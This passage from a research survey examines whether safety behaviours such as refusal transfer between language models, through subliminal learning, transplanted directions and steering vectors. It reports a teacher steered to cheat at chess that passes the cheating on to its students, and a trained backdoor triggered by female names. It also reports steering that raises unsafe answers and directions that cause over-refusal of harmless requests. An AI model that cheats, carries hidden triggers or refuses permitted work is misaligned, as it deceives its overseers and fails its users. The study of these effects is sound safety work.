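Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In the experiments with probabilities, the smallest Pythia passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher built from another model passed on more than one built from the student's own model.

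To find out why, Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. A Pythia teacher taken after 2,000 steps could influence students from much later stages, but a student taken after 2,000 steps acquired almost nothing from later teachers, even though those teachers had a stronger preference. In the number experiments, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the two stages were, accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation.

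This makes hidden transfer a less direct test of shared geometry than it seems. If a trait fails to pass between two models, their internals may not correspond, or the teacher may pass on traits poorly, or the student may be slow to acquire them. Testing each model with several partners, as both teacher and student, would help distinguish these explanations.

Transfer through ordinary text is even harder to interpret, because some of it is probably ordinary learning from faint clues. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that biases reach different student models when researchers select the training examples from existing pairs of better and worse answers. Preferences also pass between model families through answers to everyday instructions, even after filters have removed every mention of the subject. But Feng and colleagues found that about one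 in 200 of the filtered answers in a dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". In one small test, students named Catholicism about half as often after a different judge filtered the answers.

### From favourite animals to safety behaviour

Harmful tendencies can pass between models that share a base model in the same way preferences do. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained three students on its probabilities for number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passes even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it.

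Refusal is more complicated than a preference because a model must refuse some requests and answer others. The closest test is a backdoor that Dubiński and colleagues trained into a teacher, which made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, about a quarter of the teacher's rate of 95.5%. They never did so when the prompt had a male name or no name, so the behaviour remained selective. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on. Students trained on sampled numbers instead of probabilities reached at most 17.0% and needed millions of lists.

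The trait a student acquires may also differ from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences for traits similar but not identical to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that animal preferences weaken or vanish when the general instructions at the start of a conversation differ between training and testing. If a habit of refusing certain requests changed in either way, the student could refuse the wrong requests or stop refusing when used in a new product.

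None of these experiments transferred refusal between models. The evidence for transfer across different starting weights comes mainly from preferences for animals, with smaller tests on trees and colours, and the letter-counting failure is a reason not to assume that more complex behaviour would transfer too. Choosing a teacher with different pretraining should reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a model trained on its output inherits a hidden trait. Filtering the text is not enough either, because *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences survive even in faithful paraphrases. The paper suggests keeping records of which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Developers should also test the student, because a teacher's measured preference does not fully predict what it passes on.

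## When does a transplanted safety behaviour only look like the original?

Researchers often judge a transplanted behaviour by one number, such as the share of harmful prompts the target refuses, whether the behaviour reached the target through a map, a weight change or training data. A transplant can match the target's own tool on that number and still have a different effect. Detecting this requires a test on which the real behaviour and its imitation would give different results.

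### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

Sadeghi and Becker fixed their criteria before they compared carried probes with carried steering directions. For probing and steering separately, they divided the carried tool's performance by that of the target network's own tool.

| Verdict | Probe ratio | Steering ratio | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probe is shared | At least 0.8 | Below 0.5 | 1 |
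| Only steering is shared | Below 0.5 | At least 0.8 | 0 |
| Both are shared | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 | 2 |
| Neither is shared | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5, with a map that fits the concept's texts well | 0 |
| Inconclusive | Any other combination | Any other combination | 9 |

All 12 probe ratios were above 0.8, so every verdict depended on the steering ratio, which mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Probes kept more of their performance than steering did in 11 of the 12 cases, but this is only a tendency, because the cases all come from three models and two concepts and so aren't independent. The maps may also cause some of the loss in steering.

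Using AUROC favours the probes because the targets' own probes scored close to the maximum of 1, where a large loss of separation lowers the score only a little. d′ avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried one 0.89, the carried probe keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC but only 70% of the d′. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the steering directions kept in 9 of 12 cases.

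Even within a single model, where no map is involved, a probe can be good at detecting a property but comparatively weak at controlling it. The best probes for truthfulness had AUROCs of about 0.96. When Sadeghi and Becker steered with those probes, the models shifted toward true answers only 21% to 64% as much as they did with the difference of means at the same side effect on neutral text.

A harm probe that works in the target is weak evidence that adding the same direction would make the target refuse. Testing this requires adding the direction and comparing its effect with that of the target's own steering direction when both have equal side effects. Detection is enough for some purposes, and a gated defence that Bosco and Srinivasan tried performed only as well as a fixed refusal rule.

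Steering models toward "unknown" made them decline to answer much more often when their wrong answers varied than when they were repeated. On the varied answers, it raised the rate of declining by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction with the same side effect. When Sadeghi and Becker steered more strongly along the random direction, it also affected the varied answers far more than the repeated ones. Almost any steering seems to change uncertain answers, so a larger effect on varied answers does not by itself show that a direction carries the concept "unknown".

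The name of the direction may also be misleading. The model had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions that defined "unknown", so the direction may represent declining to answer more than not knowing the answer.

### Refusing without recognising harm

The same ambiguity affects refusal directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They asked which correctly handled prompts resembled the ones that models had handled wrongly.

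| Prompt | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the whole prompt, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful prompts that the model refused | Harmless prompts that the model answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless prompts that the model answered | Harmful prompts that the model refused |

The first position therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. Each position gives its own direction, and slides by Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we cannot distinguish the directions by the refusal rate.

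To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model replied "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but with the refusal direction the model generally still replied "No". They conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

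A refusal might contain the word "No", which complicates this result. Commenting on a post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal words that suit the context. If those words include "No", the unchanged answer is poor evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same.

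Swapping the meanings of the two answer words would help show whether a direction changes the model's judgement or only promotes the word "No". Under the first instruction "Certainly" means harmful, and under the second "No" does. A direction that changes the judgement to harmful would therefore produce "Certainly" under the first and "No" under the second, while one that only promotes "No" would produce "No" under both.

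Researchers usually compute refusal directions at the last token of the prompt. If that prompt includes the markers that close the user's message, transplanting the direction probably transfers the tendency to refuse but not the recognition of harm.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless prompts differed most at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to that difference at every layer (the cosine never exceeded 0.10), and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. A model like this can detect harm in every language but refuse less reliably in some. A transplanted harm probe could therefore pass its tests in every language while the target model still answered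 dangerous requests in some of them.

Refusal may also respond to different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3-7B and swapped increasingly large parts of their moral content between the two activations. The larger the part swapped, the more the model's moral judgements shifted with it. The shift in its refusals levelled off at the effect of a single harm direction, and about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. The detailed causal test covers only OLMo, so the difference between model families is provisional.

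A direction carried from OLMo to Llama could match Llama's own direction on requests about bomb-making and poison, but not on requests that are wrong without being dangerous, such as help with deceiving a friend. Standard sets of harmful prompts would not reveal this difference, much as ordinary stitching tests did not reveal that networks relied on different cues.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that OLMo's moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining (a cosine of 0.999). The finished chat model's refusal direction, however, had a cosine of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model. This fits the earlier argument that models are more likely to share concepts from pretraining than a refusal policy from fine-tuning.

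A model can refuse more requests without getting better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones, so a higher refusal rate is hard to interpret unless over-refusal is also measured. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding a refusal direction made models refuse many of 100 harmless instructions. It also scores refusal by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and scores safety separately with a classifier that judges whether the answer contains harmful material. The two scores can differ because an answer that opens with an apology can still contain harmful material.

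The harmless prompts should include some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, to catch a model that reacts only to alarming words. The harmful prompts should cover several categories of risk, since *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do.

Recognition of harm may be more useful to transplant. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from a model's own harmfulness activations. On persuasive harmful prompts that had got past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. They have not shown that the detector would work in another model, but the results for probes moved between models are a reason to try it.

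### Side effects on safety

A steering vector built for one trait can also change how a model handles harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as openness and sycophancy, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On adversarially worded requests, the rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. On plainly worded requests, it usually changed by less than 15 points.

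Under one kind of adversarial wording, the change in unsafe answers correlated strongly with how closely the trait vector aligned with the model's refusal direction. In the five larger models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed along the refusal direction made unsafe answers rarer. In the smallest model, there was no clear relationship.

One of the vectors that pointed along the refusal direction represented opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering toward it reduced unsafe answers, but in the Qwen models it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. Anyone who checked only whether the models refused harmful prompts would have mistaken this effect for a safety improvement.

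Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this shrank the average change in safety by only 15% to 25%. So the overlap is a good predictor of the effect, but the rest of the vector produces most of it. The models may have several refusal directions, or their later layers may recreate the removed part.

A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), uses a method called CAST to search for a better direction to remove. CAST looks for the direction whose removal best preserves refusals of harmful requests, provided that the vector keeps its intended effect and refusals of harmless requests do not rise. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over three traits and seven ways of wording the requests.

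| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model, and the refusal rate for harmless requests stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered rate. Li and Kasneci conclude that the vectors' harm to safety is largely separable from their intended effect.

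The practical result is good, but in the two Qwen models CAST did more than undo the increase in unsafe answers caused by steering. Unsafe answers fell below the unsteered rate. This may be because removing a learned direction can add refusal as well as take away its opposite. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0), where the second number represents refusal, and the learned direction is (0.5, −0.87). Removing the part of the vector that lies along this direction leaves (0.75, 0.43), which has a refusal component that the original lacked. Measuring each vector's refusal component before and after cleaning would show whether this happened.

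The limit on false refusals was essential. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector for accepting correction, the full method left unsafe answers 1.6 points above the unsteered rate and false refusals 1.8 points below it. With both limits removed, the method brought unsafe answers to 0.7 points below the unsteered rate by making the model refuse nearly everything, and false refusals rose by 50.4 points.

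Neither study moved vectors between models. Their results still matter for transplants, because a transplanted direction usually points partly away from the target model's own direction, and the part that differs can interfere with other behaviours. A fair test would steer the target model with each direction in turn, at strengths that produce the same intended effect. It would then compare how each direction changes the model's responses to harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks.

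### From words to actions

Many models can now call tools by issuing structured commands that search a database, publish a post or change a setting. Such a model can refuse a request in words and propose the forbidden command in the same response. A refusal direction that passes every test in ordinary chat could therefore fail to prevent the harmful action.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built their directions from the commands. They gave each source model 35 harmful scenarios in five languages, sampled four responses to each, and computed how the activations varied with the share of responses that contained a harmful call. They then fitted a map from each source model to a larger model in the same family, using only harmless tool-use prompts. Finally, they subtracted the mapped direction in the larger model, at a strength chosen so that its accuracy on legitimate tool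 tasks fell by no more than 5 points.

Harmful tool calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers could not choose an intervention strength for Qwen3.5-27B because none of its 340 development responses contained a relevant call to suppress. Across all interventions, accuracy on 914 legitimate tool tasks changed by −2.84 to +1.20 points. This rules out the possibility that the models stopped using tools altogether, but they could still be declining legitimate requests that sound suspicious.

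The large reduction in Llama is less certain than it looks. Language models produced all the labels, and no human checked them. Bonás and colleagues added two more judges, which disagreed on 59% of 952 candidate responses. The estimated reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, depending on the judge.

The controls also gave mixed results. Random directions changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.63 points in the larger models. But when the researchers tried to raise that rate in Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the transplanted direction. This suggests that beating a random direction was too easy a test here, probably because shuffled labels produce directions along which real activations vary. It doesn't settle whether the reduction was specific to harmful calls, because the comparison only covers increases.

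The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. In Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers intervened at the second-to-last of 80 layers, which leaves the model almost no computation to reconsider whether a request is harmful, so the intervention may mainly affect the choice of what to write.

A direction derived from examples in one language can be weaker in another, even within the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions reduced harmful calls by 44.4 points in the language of their examples and by 20.0 points in the other four. In Hindi, the direction derived from Hindi examples reduced harmful calls by 39.6 points, while those from other languages reduced them by an average of 5.4.

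The main results count proposed tool calls, none of which were executed. In a separate test with simulated tools that executed commands, a direction lowered the number of unsafe runs in Llama-3.1-8B from 238 to 166 out of 400. That test covered only the smaller source models, so it is not evidence about the transplants. The direct check would be to run the larger models in such an environment and count completed harmful actions in every language the product supports.

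### When inspection tools miss the mechanism

Researchers can also check a transplant by looking inside the target model. The logit lens, a common tool for this, applies the model's final readout to the activation at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words. If a transplanted direction represented refusal, one might expect refusal words on the list.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that this expectation can fail. The study tested function vectors on 12 simple word tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in six models. A function vector is a model's average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus its average activation on prompts without them. In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the model to correct answers and the lens could find those answers in the unsteered model. In 10, steering worked but the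 lens found almost nothing. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time.

A small neural network trained to decode the activations found the answers in 5 of those 10 cases, and no decoder found them in the other 5. Nadaf compared each trained decoder with an identical one trained on shuffled answers. Without that check, the decoder's scores of above 80% would have made it appear to read object colours from all six models' activations, when it had only learned which colours are common.

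Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so if it misses an answer that the model goes on to give, the answer probably came a token or two later. The model may also have computed the answer only when the steering vector was added.

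Nadaf also applied the lens while steering, which avoids the second problem. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering toward object colours raised the lens's score from 1% to 92%. In Llama, steering toward capitals left the score below 8%, even though the answers were correct. If this difference extends to safety behaviours, a direction could work in both the source and target models but leave a trace the lens can read only in the source.

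The angle between a transplanted direction and the model's own can also be misleading, as it was for the sentiment directions carried into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker carried a direction for "unknown" from Qwen into Gemma. Its cosine with Gemma's own direction was −0.36, yet it made Gemma decline uncertain questions 7 percentage points more often, compared with 1 point for a random direction.

Researchers can try an inspection tool on the target's native direction before relying on it. If the tool finds nothing there either, a blank result for the transplant is no evidence that the transplant failed. Finding refusal words doesn't establish that the model judged a request harmful, because the cake test showed that such words can appear without that judgement.

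### An invented case

In this example with invented numbers, a team transplants a refusal direction into a chat model and tests it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It then repeats the test with a control direction of equal size.

| Condition | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Carried direction | 90 | 50 | 40 |
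| Control direction | 80 | 45 | 35 |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 40 to 90. The control direction accounts for 40 of those 50 extra refusals, so at most 10 depend on what the team transplanted. Refusals of harmless prompts rose almost as much, from 5 to 50. The gap between the two refusal rates is only 5 points wider than under the control, and with 100 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points either way.

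The model may not have become any better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If its scores for each kind of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, d′, the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, was 1.39 before the intervention and 1.28 after it. After the transplant, the model refused half of the harmless prompts and 90 of the harmful ones. If it had kept its original d′ and only become more willing to refuse, it would have refused about 92 of the harmful prompts when refusing half of the harmless ones.

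The trade-off depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the transplant would refuse 50 more harmful requests and 4,455 more harmless ones. The same 90 refusals would be impressive if harmless refusals had stayed at 5 and the control had left both figures unchanged.

Now suppose that an improved version refuses all 100 harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

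p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the true failure rate were 3%, a perfect score would still occur about one time in twenty. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, and a 3% rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers per million such requests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Repeated trials of the same prompt add less information than new prompts. In the study by Bonás and colleagues, the 340 Qwen responses without a relevant call came from only 17 scenarios. If the responses were independent, the upper limit on the rate of such calls would be 0.9%. If responses to the same scenario always agreed, there would in effect be 17 trials, and the limit would be 16%. In another set of 2,560 responses, the smaller Qwen model proposed two harmful calls, both in the same family of scenarios.
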